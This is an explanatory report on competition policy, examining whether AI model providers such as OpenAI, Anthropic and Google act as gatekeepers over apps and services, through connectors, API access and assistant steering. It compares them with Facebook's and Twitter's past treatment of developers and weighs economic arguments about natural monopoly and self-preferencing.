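# AI model providers as gatekeepers between users and software

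## How a model provider comes to stand between users and software

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Model providers build these models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also run the assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These assistants take requests in ordinary language, and people now use them for tasks that used to require opening a separate program or website, such as finding a flat or ordering groceries. A software company may therefore buy a provider's model as a component and also reach some of its customers through the same provider's assistant.

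Facebook and other large platforms gained a comparable position over the companies that built software on them. A gatekeeper is a company that other businesses must go through to reach their customers. Its resulting ability to set terms for those businesses is called platform power. Some observers think model providers are becoming gatekeepers, some think rivalry among providers will prevent it, and others expect the companies that already control phones, browsers and workplace software to keep control of access to users.

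### Four layers and two roles

*AI Neutrality*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, foundation models and applications. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. Some companies, such as Google, work in every layer. Google designs chips, rents out cloud computing, builds the Gemini models and puts them into its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic buy much of what they need from the lower two layers and compete in the upper two. The conflict with software companies arises between those upper two layers.

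A lawyer might draft contracts in Harvey, a legal product that runs on models from OpenAI and other providers. The lawyer pays Harvey and may never think about OpenAI, while Harvey pays to use the models. Harvey is an independent app, meaning software that runs on a provider's model but is made by another company, and OpenAI is one of its suppliers.

A diner might ask ChatGPT for a table on Friday night and book it through OpenTable without visiting OpenTable's site. OpenTable need not run on any OpenAI model for this to work. OpenAI has the interface role, so the diner deals with OpenAI first.

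The same company can hold both roles and also compete with its own customers. Windsurf, a tool that writes and reviews code, had a default model based on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code.

### Booking a table through an assistant

An assistant reaches outside software mostly through connectors, links that let it read from or act in another company's product. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for joining AI applications to tools and data. OpenAI built its own system on the same standard, so a connector written for ChatGPT can in principle run in any assistant that adopts it. (OpenAI calls its connectors "apps" and packages them in "plugins".)

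Under MCP, the outside company runs a server that offers a set of tools, such as one that looks up free tables. The assistant is the host, and it opens a client for each server it connects to. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the host controls which connections exist, enforces the rules on consent and handles the user's authorisations. The standard covers only the exchange of information, and its documentation leaves it to each AI application how to use its model and what to do with the material that comes back. Although the standard is open, the host decides which servers to connect to and when to use them.

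A restaurant booking can start with a request such as "find me a table for four on Friday". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant may add details from the user's approximate location and saved memories, so a San Francisco user who once mentioned being vegan gets a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. This excludes some restaurants before any outside company receives the request.

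Next the model determines whether it needs outside software. OpenAI's *User Interaction*, written for developers, lists the factors: the conversation so far, any brand that the user or the search results mention, each service's description of its own tools, and whether the user has already linked an account. If no linked tool is an obvious match, the model uses its built-in abilities. A user who opens the request with a service's name gets that service automatically. Lesser-known services therefore depend on the model's selection much more than brands that people ask for by name.

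OpenAI chose in advance which restaurant booking services ChatGPT supports. *ChatGPT can now help secure your spot at a restaurant* (Android Authority, 2026) covered the August 2026 launch of bookings through OpenTable, Resy and Yelp in ChatGPT's web search. A "Reserve" button appears only where a supported booking service has information on the restaurant. A restaurant that takes bookings through another system can still appear in the answer, but without the button.

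Other services get in through a directory with explicit admission rules. In its *Plugin guidelines*, OpenAI asks that a plugin offer something ChatGPT's built-in capabilities do not already cover. Read strictly, this rule leaves outside developers less room each time OpenAI adds a function to ChatGPT. Plugins may sell physical goods but not subscriptions or digital content. They may not carry advertising, add a surcharge for customers who come through ChatGPT, or offer a worse version of a feature than the company's own website does. Anthropic charges nothing for a place in its directory and promises everyone the same review process, though it allows rare exceptions to its standard terms for strategic partners. Listed software must also comply with future changes to Anthropic's directory policy.

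When several admitted services could do the same job, someone has to choose among them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps*, Claude shows every connected service that fits, ordered by likely usefulness and without paid placement, and lets the user choose. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant and may suggest others. OpenAI reserves "enhanced distribution opportunities", such as proactive suggestions, for plugins with strong usefulness and user satisfaction. Under both policies, the provider defines and applies the measure of usefulness, and outside companies have little means of checking the result.

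The assistant then calls the booking service with the date and party size and displays the free times it returns. In ChatGPT the user selects a time and confirms the details, sometimes inside the conversation and sometimes on the booking service's own pages. The outside company also helps decide what the assistant can do. *About Booking.com Connector*, the travel company's guide for Claude users, describes a connector that searches for places to stay but takes no bookings or payments and gives no access to the customer's account. Customers who want to book must follow a link to Booking.com.

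OpenAI and OpenTable each get part of the data. ChatGPT may ask permission to pass on the diner's name and email address. OpenTable then sends the confirmation and handles any change or cancellation, because ChatGPT does not save the reservation. OpenTable can therefore still write to the diner, but OpenAI has the conversation that led to the booking, including the restaurants the diner turned down. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* allows the assistant to keep relevant information in its memory where permitted. On personal plans, OpenAI may also train its models on eligible conversations if the user's setting permits it. Anthropic does not train its models on data from connected apps.

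Providers have mostly charged little or nothing in fees so far. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a small fee on each purchase. By November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026), the company had dropped Instant Checkout and turned to helping users discover businesses. That same month it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, including actions in other software) pay for things once the user approves. Owen (2026), in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*, cites a CNBC report that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases "to start".

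An agent can also bypass the directory by opening a restaurant's website and filling in the form as a person would. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that this makes it nearly impossible to keep software closed. They point to WebArena, a test of agents on realistic websites, where the best score rose from about 9% in March 2023 to about 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people. If they are right, people can use a service through an assistant even if it isn't in the directory, and the service loses some of its power to keep assistants out. The assistant's provider still controls which website the agent visits first.

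### An independent app calling a model

A software company can also buy access to a model, so that its users reach the model through its app. Suppose a lawyer uploads a lease to a legal app and asks for the risky clauses. The app adds its own instructions and perhaps some relevant case law, then sends everything to the provider through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The request specifies which model to use. The provider runs that model on its computers and returns text, which the app checks, formats and shows under its own brand. The provider bills the software company based on usage.

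Here the app keeps its customers, sets its prices and controls the interface. The provider's control is less direct and starts with access, since it decides whose accounts to open and can later close them. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that some refusals are legitimate, such as those to criminal groups, but worry about refusals that protect the provider's other businesses.

Price increases work more gradually. The app's margin is what remains of the customer's fee after paying for the model, so a price increase directly reduces it. A provider with a competing product does not have to pay another company for the model.

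Preferential treatment in speed is harder to detect. A provider can serve some customers before others when capacity is short, and a slow answer looks much the same whether the cause is heavy demand or a low place in the queue. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a precedent from cloud computing, the layer below model providers, where the US Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had pushed a start-up back in the line for its best chips to serve a model developer it had partnered with.

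The provider also chooses which model versions to sell through the API, when to release them there and when to retire them. A provider with its own app could give that app the newest model first. The provider writes the usage terms, which govern what an app may do with the model and the text it returns.

An app can protect itself by not relying on one provider. Windsurf let its users choose among more than 20 models from several companies. Microsoft's Copilot assistant first relied heavily on OpenAI, but Microsoft has since combined its own models with external ones to reduce that reliance, according to *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre. An app can also use an open-weight model, whose files are published for anyone to download. The app then runs the model on machines of its choosing, so the model's developer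 cannot slow it down, though the licence may still impose conditions.

### The economic terms

Whether any of these levers gives a provider power depends on how easily the other side can leave. Network effects can make leaving harder. They exist when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people or businesses join, as a messaging app does when a user's friends sign up. ICLE considers these effects weak for foundation models, since one person gains little from another person's use of the same model. An assistant might still develop them indirectly, if many users attract many connectors, which then attract more users.

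Multi-homing means using several competing services at once, as when a restaurant takes bookings through both OpenTable and Resy, or a person has both ChatGPT and Gemini on their phone. A switching cost is the money, time or data a user or business loses by moving to a rival. For example, a legal app that changes models has to rewrite and retest its instructions, and someone who leaves an assistant after two years may lose everything it has stored about them. Where multi-homing is common and switching costs are low, a provider that worsens its terms should lose customers quickly.

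Self-preferencing occurs when a platform favours its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. The standard example is Google Shopping. In 2021, the EU's General Court found that Google had treated rival price-comparison services less favourably than its own in search results. Cases inside an AI assistant may be less clear. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that items with the feature would get no preference in product results, but that the feature's availability would be a factor in ranking merchants that sold the same product. This could unfairly favour OpenAI's own payment service, or it could fairly reflect what buyers find convenient.

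Foreclosure shuts a rival out of a market by denying or worsening its access to something it needs. In the EU's case against Microsoft, the General Court held that building a media player into Windows gave that player a presence on computers that rival players could not match by other means. A provider that withdrew its model from a competing app would foreclose that app only if no comparable model were available elsewhere.

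### Three separate questions

Arguments about model providers often conflate power over the apps that run on their models, power over the services behind their assistants, and dominance in the legal sense. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Ramzanali and Rajan report an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic took 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%, which is relevant to power over apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, which is relevant to power over services. OpenAI has the larger audience, but Anthropic has the larger share of API spending. A coding start-up might find it hard to do without Claude, while a restaurant has no need for it.

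To find a company legally dominant, a court or regulator defines a market and judges the company's position in it. A model provider could have real power over a few hundred apps that depend on it and still not meet that test. In EU law, "gatekeeper" covers only companies that regulators have formally designated, so a provider may be a gatekeeper in the everyday sense without being one under EU law.

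## What Facebook and Twitter did to software built on their platforms

The comparison between model providers and Facebook rests mostly on events between 2007 and 2018. Facebook invited other companies to build on its service, and many came to depend on it. Facebook then charged some of them and cut others off. Twitter treated the makers of third-party Twitter apps similarly.

Much of the detail on Facebook comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the antitrust suit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in December 2020. The court had to treat the FTC's allegations as true at that stage, so its account of how Facebook handled developers is the agency's version, which was never tested at trial.

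### What Facebook offered developers

In 2007 Facebook released Facebook Platform, a set of tools for building apps that ran inside Facebook's website. Developers made games, page-design tools and video-sharing tools, and earned money from advertising or selling virtual goods. In 2010 Facebook extended the tools to software outside its site. Its Find Friends API let someone using an independent chess app, for example, see which Facebook friends already played and invite the rest. Other APIs let people sign in to outside sites with a Facebook account, or press a "Like" button on those sites that posted to their Facebook profile.

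Developers gained a large audience whose friendships Facebook had already mapped, so users of a new app did not have to find each other again. Facebook gained data on what its users did elsewhere. By July 2012, people were sharing nearly a billion items a day back to Facebook through these links.

### Zynga's payment terms

Zynga, the maker of FarmVille, became the largest game company on Facebook. Its games spread because players asked their Facebook friends for help. In early 2010 Facebook limited the messages that games could send through its site, and Zynga later told investors that it had lost players as a result. That May the two companies signed a five-year deal. Zynga adopted Facebook Credits, Facebook's payment system, and Facebook kept 30% of what players spent. From July 2011 Facebook required Credits in every game on its site.

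Fees and advertising from Zynga made up about 12% of Facebook's 2011 revenue, according to Facebook's 2012 prospectus. Zynga depended on Facebook far more, and warned in its own prospectus that substantially all of its revenue and players came through Facebook.

Facebook could charge Zynga a 30% fee because Zynga had nowhere else to find its players. The fee was not an attack on a competitor, since Facebook had no farming game of its own to protect.

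### Rules against competing apps

Facebook placed extra restrictions on potential competitors. In July 2011 it barred apps inside its site from linking to or promoting apps on any competing social platform. In 2012 it told developers of standalone apps not to export Facebook user data to a competing social network without permission. In 2013 it extended the ban to exports to any product or service that "replicates a core Facebook product or service".

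Facebook enforced these rules by withdrawing API access. In January 2013 it blocked Vine, Twitter's new app for six-second videos, within hours of its launch. That year it also cut off Path, a social network that limited how many friends a person could have, and Circle, a local social network. In August it blocked several messaging apps at once.

The effects varied, partly because some apps had other ways to reach users. The FTC alleged that Circle had been gaining 600,000 to 800,000 users a day, and that the number of new users fell to nearly zero after it lost Find Friends. Such a drop would be expected, since Circle grew by showing people which friends had already joined. Vine lost the same access but could draw on Twitter's audience, and within three months it was the top free app in Apple's US store.

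The FTC also alleged that the cut-offs deterred other developers from adding social features. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the features developers chose not to build.

### The internal emails

Developers could read Facebook's rules but not the discussions behind them. Some of those discussions became public on 5 December 2018, when a UK parliamentary committee released about 250 pages of internal Facebook documents as part of its *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* inquiry. The committee had seized them from Six4Three, the developer of a defunct app that searched for bikini photos, according to PBS's *UK accuses Facebook of giving certain companies preferential access to users’ data* (2018). Six4Three was suing Facebook over its loss of access to data.

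On the day Vine launched, Justin Osofsky, a Facebook executive, wrote that the app let people find their friends through Facebook, and that Facebook would shut off this access unless anyone objected. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, replied, "Yup, go for it." Zuckerberg had explained the general concern in a November 2012 email, writing that helping people share through a developer's app "may be good for the world but it's not good for us" unless they also shared back to Facebook.

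Other emails were about what to charge developers. In October 2012 Zuckerberg considered a fee of about ten cents per user per year, which developers could cover by buying Facebook's advertising or using its payment system. In September 2013 an employee proposed requiring certain apps to spend $250,000 a year on mobile advertising to keep their data access. Facebook responded that it had explored such ideas but had kept the platform free. The emails are better evidence of what Facebook thought it could demand than of what it collected.

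Facebook dropped its rule against apps that copied its core functions in the week the emails came out. The FTC alleged that Facebook did so because it expected public scrutiny, and that it might bring the rule back later.

### Closing off friends' data

Until 2014, a person who installed an app could give it data about friends who had never installed it. In April of that year Facebook announced it would end this practice and gave existing apps until April 2015 to adjust. There were good reasons for the change, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal, as City A.M.'s *Facebook documents* recounts, involved data on 87 million users that apps had gathered through those users' friends. The change also ended businesses that depended on the data, including Six4Three's.

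Facebook let some companies keep access to friends' data after the 2015 deadline, according to Press Gazette's *‘We’ve never sold people’s data’* (2018). Research Live's *Parliament releases Facebook documents* names Netflix and Lyft among the companies on Facebook's "whitelist". Damian Collins, the committee's chair, wrote that it was unclear how Facebook had decided which companies to include.

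*UK Gov pulls back the curtain on Facebook data policies* (Davies, 2018) quotes Facebook's defence that Six4Three had cherry-picked the documents. That is a fair reason for caution, since Six4Three was suing the company. But although Facebook had a sound reason for the rule, which was to protect people who had never agreed to share their data, exceptions for chosen partners are hard to reconcile with that purpose.

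### Twitter and its outside apps

In Twitter's early years, many people read it through clients, which were apps made by other companies. In 2010 Twitter bought one of these, Tweetie, and turned it into its official iPhone app. From then on Twitter competed with the other client makers while supplying the posts their apps displayed. In March 2011 it told developers to stop building apps that reproduced its own.

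Twitter backed this advice with limits in August 2012. A new client now needed Twitter's permission to serve more than 100,000 users, and a client already above that number could grow only to twice its current size. Twitter still allowed the apps, but the limits left their developers little reason to invest. Twitter wanted people to see its service in one consistent form, and it earned its money from advertising, which outside clients might not show.

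Clients such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific survived under these limits for another decade. On 12 January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, they stopped working without warning. A week later Twitter added a clause to its developer agreement that prohibited substitutes for its own apps. In February it announced, with one week's notice, that it would end free use of its API. After some delays, it published prices in late March. The remaining free tier was of little use except for posting, a basic tier cost $100 a month, and contracts for large users reportedly began at about $42,000 a month. The new terms affected researchers and makers of small automated accounts as well as competitors.

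### Why developers could not leave

Facebook's rules did not forbid a developer who disliked its terms from building the same app for Google+, Google's social network, launched in 2011. The court counted this in Facebook's favour. But most of the app's users had few friends on Google+, and a game that relies on asking friends for help is not much fun without them.

Users could not bring their friends along either. From 2010 Facebook let people download their own data, but a file of friends' names does not connect anyone to those friends on another service. Facebook's 2012 rule also stopped developers from transferring the connections for users. A circle of friends would have had to agree on a new network and move at about the same time. The network effect had become a switching cost, which a better app or a lower price does little to reduce.

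In January 2023, Tapbots, the maker of the Twitter app Tweetbot, released a similar app for Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers. Tapbots could reuse its design and much of its code, but most of the people its customers wanted to read stayed on Twitter.

### What the courts decided about Facebook

In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint because the agency had not explained how it arrived at Facebook's alleged market share of more than 60%. He still assessed the claims about developers, to guide the parties. He reasoned that even a monopolist generally has no duty to deal with its competitors, so Facebook broke no law merely by adopting a policy of refusing them access. The claim about Vine was weak because Facebook had blocked Vine so early that the two had no previous relationship to end.

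The FTC had a stronger argument about apps that had used Facebook's APIs and then lost access. US law makes a narrow exception where a monopolist gives up a profitable arrangement solely to harm a rival, and Judge Boasberg accepted that some of the cut-offs might qualify. But they had all happened in 2013, and the statute the FTC relied on allows a court order only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC could have pursued past conduct through its own administrative proceedings, but it had not done so.

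The FTC also argued that Facebook had attached illegal conditions to access. Boasberg agreed that banning developers from working with other social networks could have been unlawful, but found that Facebook's rules were narrower. Under the 2011 rule, a developer could not link from an app on Facebook to its Google+ version, but could still build the Google+ version.

The FTC's amended complaint included a developer whose access Facebook had restricted in 2016. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2022), Boasberg found that this restriction was still too long ago. He let the case continue on Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but barred the FTC from demanding evidence about the developer rules. A group of states also lost a parallel suit, and an appeals court upheld that result in April 2023 (date from Digital Policy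 Alert's *District Court of Columbia authorizes FTC lawsuit on Facebook*).

The FTC lost the rest of its case in November 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the agency had to prove that Meta, Facebook's parent company, holds a monopoly today. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, namely Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the much smaller MeWe. Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, which left Meta with about 30% of the time people spent on these apps. With TikTok included but not YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%, which Boasberg also considered too low.

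Boasberg left open whether Meta had been a monopoly in the past, and his judgment did not find that Facebook had lacked power over developers in 2013. But people had changed how they used the apps. Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. Most of the rest goes to material that an algorithm selects, largely short videos from strangers. TikTok reached more than 170 million Americans a month without rebuilding Facebook's network of friendships, because its main feed did not need one. Facebook's hold on users was strong against other social networks but much weaker against a different kind of product.

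The FTC gave notice of its appeal in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). It argues that the court should have judged Meta's position as of when the FTC sued, not as of the trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). The agency was still pressing the appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). If Boasberg's approach stands, a company that dominates a fast-changing market for several years may lose its dominance before a court rules on how it used it, which would do little for developers that went out of business in the meantime.

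### Four conditions to test

Facebook and Twitter had four advantages that help to explain their power over developers. One can check whether AI providers have each of them.

Users could not easily leave these platforms. Whether the same is true of AI assistants depends on how many people regularly use more than one, what they lose by switching, and whether they go elsewhere when a provider raises its price or makes its product worse. Widespread use of several assistants would count against the comparison with Facebook, but only if people divide their requests among them and don't just keep a spare one installed.

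Some businesses could reach their users only through the platform. This was almost entirely true of Zynga but not of Vine. For a company that appears inside an assistant, the questions are what share of its customers arrive that way, and how many would still find it through its own app, a search engine or an app store if the provider removed it. An independent app depends on a provider for a model instead of an audience, so the question is whether another company's model could do the same work at a similar cost.

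Facebook and Twitter had products that competed with software built on their platforms, which gave Facebook a reason to cut off Vine and Twitter a reason to limit third-party clients. A platform can also charge heavily without a competing product, as Zynga's fee shows. An AI model provider that sells a coding tool likewise competes with other coding tools, though perhaps not with legal or travel software. Stronger evidence would be a provider giving its rivals worse access, prices or speed than similar customers that do not compete with it.

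Facebook and Twitter could change their platforms' rules on their own. Facebook tightened its policies three years in a row, and Twitter shut out third-party clients before it published the rule. Whether AI providers have the same freedom can be judged by how much notice their contracts guarantee, whether a law or a standard outside their control limits what they can change, and what happens when they impose worse terms. A provider that announces worse terms and then withdraws them because customers start to leave does not have the freedom that Facebook had.

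## The argument that model providers are becoming gatekeepers

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) gives the shortest version of the argument. Wheeler formerly chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone and internet companies. The paper describes AI models as the latest in a series of essential services, after railways, telephones and broadband, whose owners could favour their own businesses.

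Proponents argue that the most capable models, known as frontier models, cost so much to build that few firms can do it, so most AI start-ups rent one. They add that the firms renting out these models also sell applications, which gives them both the means and a motive to favour their own applications over those of their customers.

The argument so far concerns the provider's role as a supplier to the apps that run on its model. A related argument, about the provider's role as an interface, is that an assistant can steer people among competing services as a search engine does. This argument depends more on users' habits than on the cost of models.

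### Why few firms build frontier models

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, separate the costs of training a model, adapting it to a particular field, and running it each time someone sends a request. Training costs the most. The computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Answering one more request costs very little by comparison.

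Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a year to run for each customer, and there are 100 million customers. A single firm serving all of them spends $15 per customer. If two firms train their own models and split the customers evenly, each spends $25 per customer. If one firm gains more customers than the other, it can charge less and still make money, so its lead tends to grow.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can meet all the demand at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. The term doesn't imply that the firm behaves badly. People who consider AI model provision a natural monopoly usually prefer utility-style rules to break-ups, because each piece of a broken-up firm would have to pay to train its own models.

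Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, saw a tendency towards concentration only in the most capable models, and expected strong competition among the rest. Models also have economies of scope, because one model can check code, edit a letter and plan a holiday, spreading its training cost over many uses. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, add that a newcomer must buy chips and cloud computing from markets that are themselves concentrated. They doubt that open models solve the problem, since these need the same chips and data centres.

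It is well established that few firms can afford to develop frontier models, but the claim that their number will keep shrinking is a prediction. If the market yields $30 billion a year after running costs, and staying at the frontier costs $10 billion a year, the market can support three firms. If the cost then triples while the market only doubles, it can support two. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the cost or the market will grow faster.

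Korinek and Vipra's view shifted between the two papers. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, models from 16 developers outscored the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers, and providers' prices barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra wrote that there would be little reason to worry about concentration if competition stayed that fierce.

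Low prices do not show that the market for AI models will stay competitive. Once several firms have paid for training, each can gain customers by cutting its price towards the cost of running its model, and none of them then recovers what it spent on training. This happens whether the market stays competitive or later consolidates. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms went through years of rivalry and losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

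The natural-monopoly claim also matters less for apps that don't need the best model. A coding agent that works alone for hours probably needs it, but an app that summarises leases may do well with a cheaper model from the previous year.

### Why providers sell applications too

Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a prominent start-up investor, had built their products around AI from the beginning, and that nearly all relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for their models. New start-ups are an extreme case of this dependence. If the maker of an established accounting package added an AI feature and its model provider cut it off, it would lose the feature but could still sell the package.

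No one disputes that model providers also sell applications. Google has put Gemini into Search, Gmail and Maps. Anthropic sells Claude Code for programming and Claude Cowork for office work, and OpenAI has been buying app developers in coding, personal finance and health.

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) attributes providers' move into applications to the economics of the models. Competitors quickly copy each other's advances, so the models become hard to tell apart and selling access to them earns little. Providers then look to applications for the profits to pay for their data centres. J.P. Morgan estimated that investors would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to earn a 10% return. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software and information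 to those professions, fell sharply.

If models are so alike that nobody can charge much for them, providers have a strong motive to become gatekeepers but less power to do so, because an app that gets poor treatment from one provider can move to another. The argument therefore holds only if models still differ enough to keep apps from leaving, despite being similar enough to squeeze profits.

A model provider can become a gatekeeper for an app whose developers have spent months fitting it to that provider's model. A Brookings commentary argues that it could also happen because all three leading providers are moving into the same business applications, so all three could refuse to serve the same competitors. It concedes that a refusal might not shut those competitors out today, because developers still have good alternatives, including open models from China.

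Combining the two businesses can also be good for users, because a provider that makes its own app doesn't charge itself a markup on the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds that when a model developer merges with a company that puts the model to use, the merged firm has more reason to invest in adapting the model because it no longer pays a licence fee. The paper also finds that the firm loses the gains from switching to a better model if it ties itself to its own.

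### When favouring its own app would pay

A provider can hurt a competing app by refusing access, slowing it down or withholding its best model. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using its services to build a competing product. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model more capable than the one it sold generally, to about a dozen partners. Such a limit may be justified for safety reasons and still leave those partners' competitors worse off. Ramzanali and Wheeler also worry that a provider could study how customers use its model and copy their products.

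Having these means does not make using them profitable, because the provider earns money from the apps it would be hurting. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when it would. In that model, a provider gives competing apps worse service than its own app when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the provider gains as customers move to its own app. α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own app, S is that app's market share, and s is each competitor's market share. The right side is the API revenue the provider loses. p is the price competitors pay for access, ρ is the chance that a competitor uses the provider at all, η is how sharply that chance falls when service gets worse, and q is the quality of service competitors receive.

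Suppose a competing coding app brings the provider $1 million a month in profit, and slowing it down would move customers worth $300,000 a month to the provider's own app. If there is a 50% chance that the competitor would switch providers in response, the expected loss is $500,000 a month, and the provider earns more by not slowing the app down. If the competitor has no comparable provider to switch to and the chance is only 10%, the expected loss is $100,000 a month, and slowing it down is profitable.

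The result therefore depends heavily on η, which in practice means how easily an app can leave its provider. Besanson's model contains only one provider, so it cannot show whether competition among providers makes leaving easy. People who expect competition to protect app developers object mainly on this point. They accept that providers have a motive to discriminate but deny that discrimination would be profitable.

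Besanson also applies the formula to real companies, using figures based partly on public data and partly on the author's judgment. The estimated incentive is strongest for Google and OpenAI. It is close to zero for Anthropic's consumer assistant, because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and API customers. The exception is coding, where Claude Code competes with apps that buy the same models. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than those apps. Anthropic did cut off the coding app Windsurf in 2025, which shows that a provider can refuse access but not that it quietly slows competitors down.

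The incentive to treat developers equally can also change over time. A provider might do so while developers are choosing a model, then let service get worse once switching would be expensive. Facebook followed a similar course, opening its platform to developers early on and restricting it later, so good treatment today is weak evidence of good treatment later.

### A series of short-lived leaders

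Many critics of the argument point out that no provider stays ahead for long. Anthropic briefly topped the user-voted leaderboard in March 2024, and Google displaced OpenAI there that August, after which OpenAI released an update and regained first place. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices point the same way. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026), an OECD index of language-model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. (An app's bill may still rise, because agents use far more text per task.)

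Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a market like this can be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months after a major release. They think this could be riskier for app developers than an ordinary monopoly, because small leads grow into lasting control when technology changes quickly.

The argument holds only if a provider can turn its lead in models into a permanent advantage in applications before another provider takes the lead. Suppose one provider's model is clearly the best for coding for four months. The provider has to hold something back from other coding apps, because selling them the model on equal terms would give its own app no advantage. The next-best model also has to be noticeably worse, or apps without access to the best one could switch suppliers. And customers who move to the provider's app have to stay after the four months end.

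This last condition depends on how quickly customers leave. Suppose 30 of every 100 customers move to the provider's app during its lead. If 10% of them leave each month afterwards, about 8 are left a year later. If only 2% leave each month, about 24 are left, so the next leader starts in a market where the provider has kept most of the customers it gained.

Customers' loyalty matters less if the competing app goes out of business. A start-up that loses a third of its revenue in four months may run out of money before another company takes the lead, or investors may foresee the danger and never fund it. In these cases a temporary advantage does permanent damage, and this is the more convincing version of the reply.

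The evidence that small leads compound is mixed. Ramzanali and Rajan cite Vipra and Korinek, who discussed first-mover advantages among model providers, not among apps. When OpenAI lost its technical lead in 2024, it kept a large lead in users, which supports the claim. But its share of business spending on model APIs fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, so business customers were less loyal.

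The evidence from coding tools is also mixed. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and the independent app Cursor were already popular when Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. A year later, the three had roughly equal shares, according to figures that Brookings cites, though Besanson cites a higher share for Claude Code, 54%. A newcomer was able to catch up with the early leaders, but it was a model provider.

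A serial monopoly would also hurt different groups than Facebook's position did. If several providers took turns in the lead and each won customers for its own apps, users could still choose among several companies' apps. Independent developers would bear most of the loss, and users would lose whatever those developers would have invented.

The objection would fail altogether if one provider gained a lasting lead. Korinek and Vipra describe how this could happen through an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the company with the best AI uses it to build the next model faster than its competitors can. The first stage of this loop has begun, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. No company has gained a lasting lead so far. The loop would produce one only if AI improves faster than further progress gets harder, and if competitors' own AI doesn't speed them up just as much.

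The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj give a different reason to expect concentration. They argue that established companies can withhold what they call complementary assets, the specialised infrastructure and capabilities that a firm needs to enter the market. On this view a provider could lose its technical lead and keep its power, so the frequent changes at the top of the leaderboard would be much less reassuring.

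### Steering users through an assistant

A developer unhappy with a model can look for another, but a travel company unhappy with its treatment in ChatGPT cannot take ChatGPT's users elsewhere, because they chose the assistant. The interface argument therefore resembles the Facebook case more than the supplier argument does, and it would still apply if every model were equally good. Korinek and Vipra already thought in 2024 that ChatGPT might be turning into a platform, when OpenAI let outside companies offer customised versions of it.

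Model providers are usually compared to Google Search, where the order of results affects which businesses people visit. An assistant may narrow the choice further. Someone who asks it to plan a weekend in Lisbon may get a single itinerary and never learn which hotels or booking services it left out.

In Besanson's model, a provider sends more requests to its own services when it earns more from them, when users are less attentive, and when outsiders have more trouble seeing how the assistant chose. Outsiders may have more trouble with assistants than with search engines, because the owner of a shopping site could search Google and check the site's position, but an assistant tailors its answer to each user.

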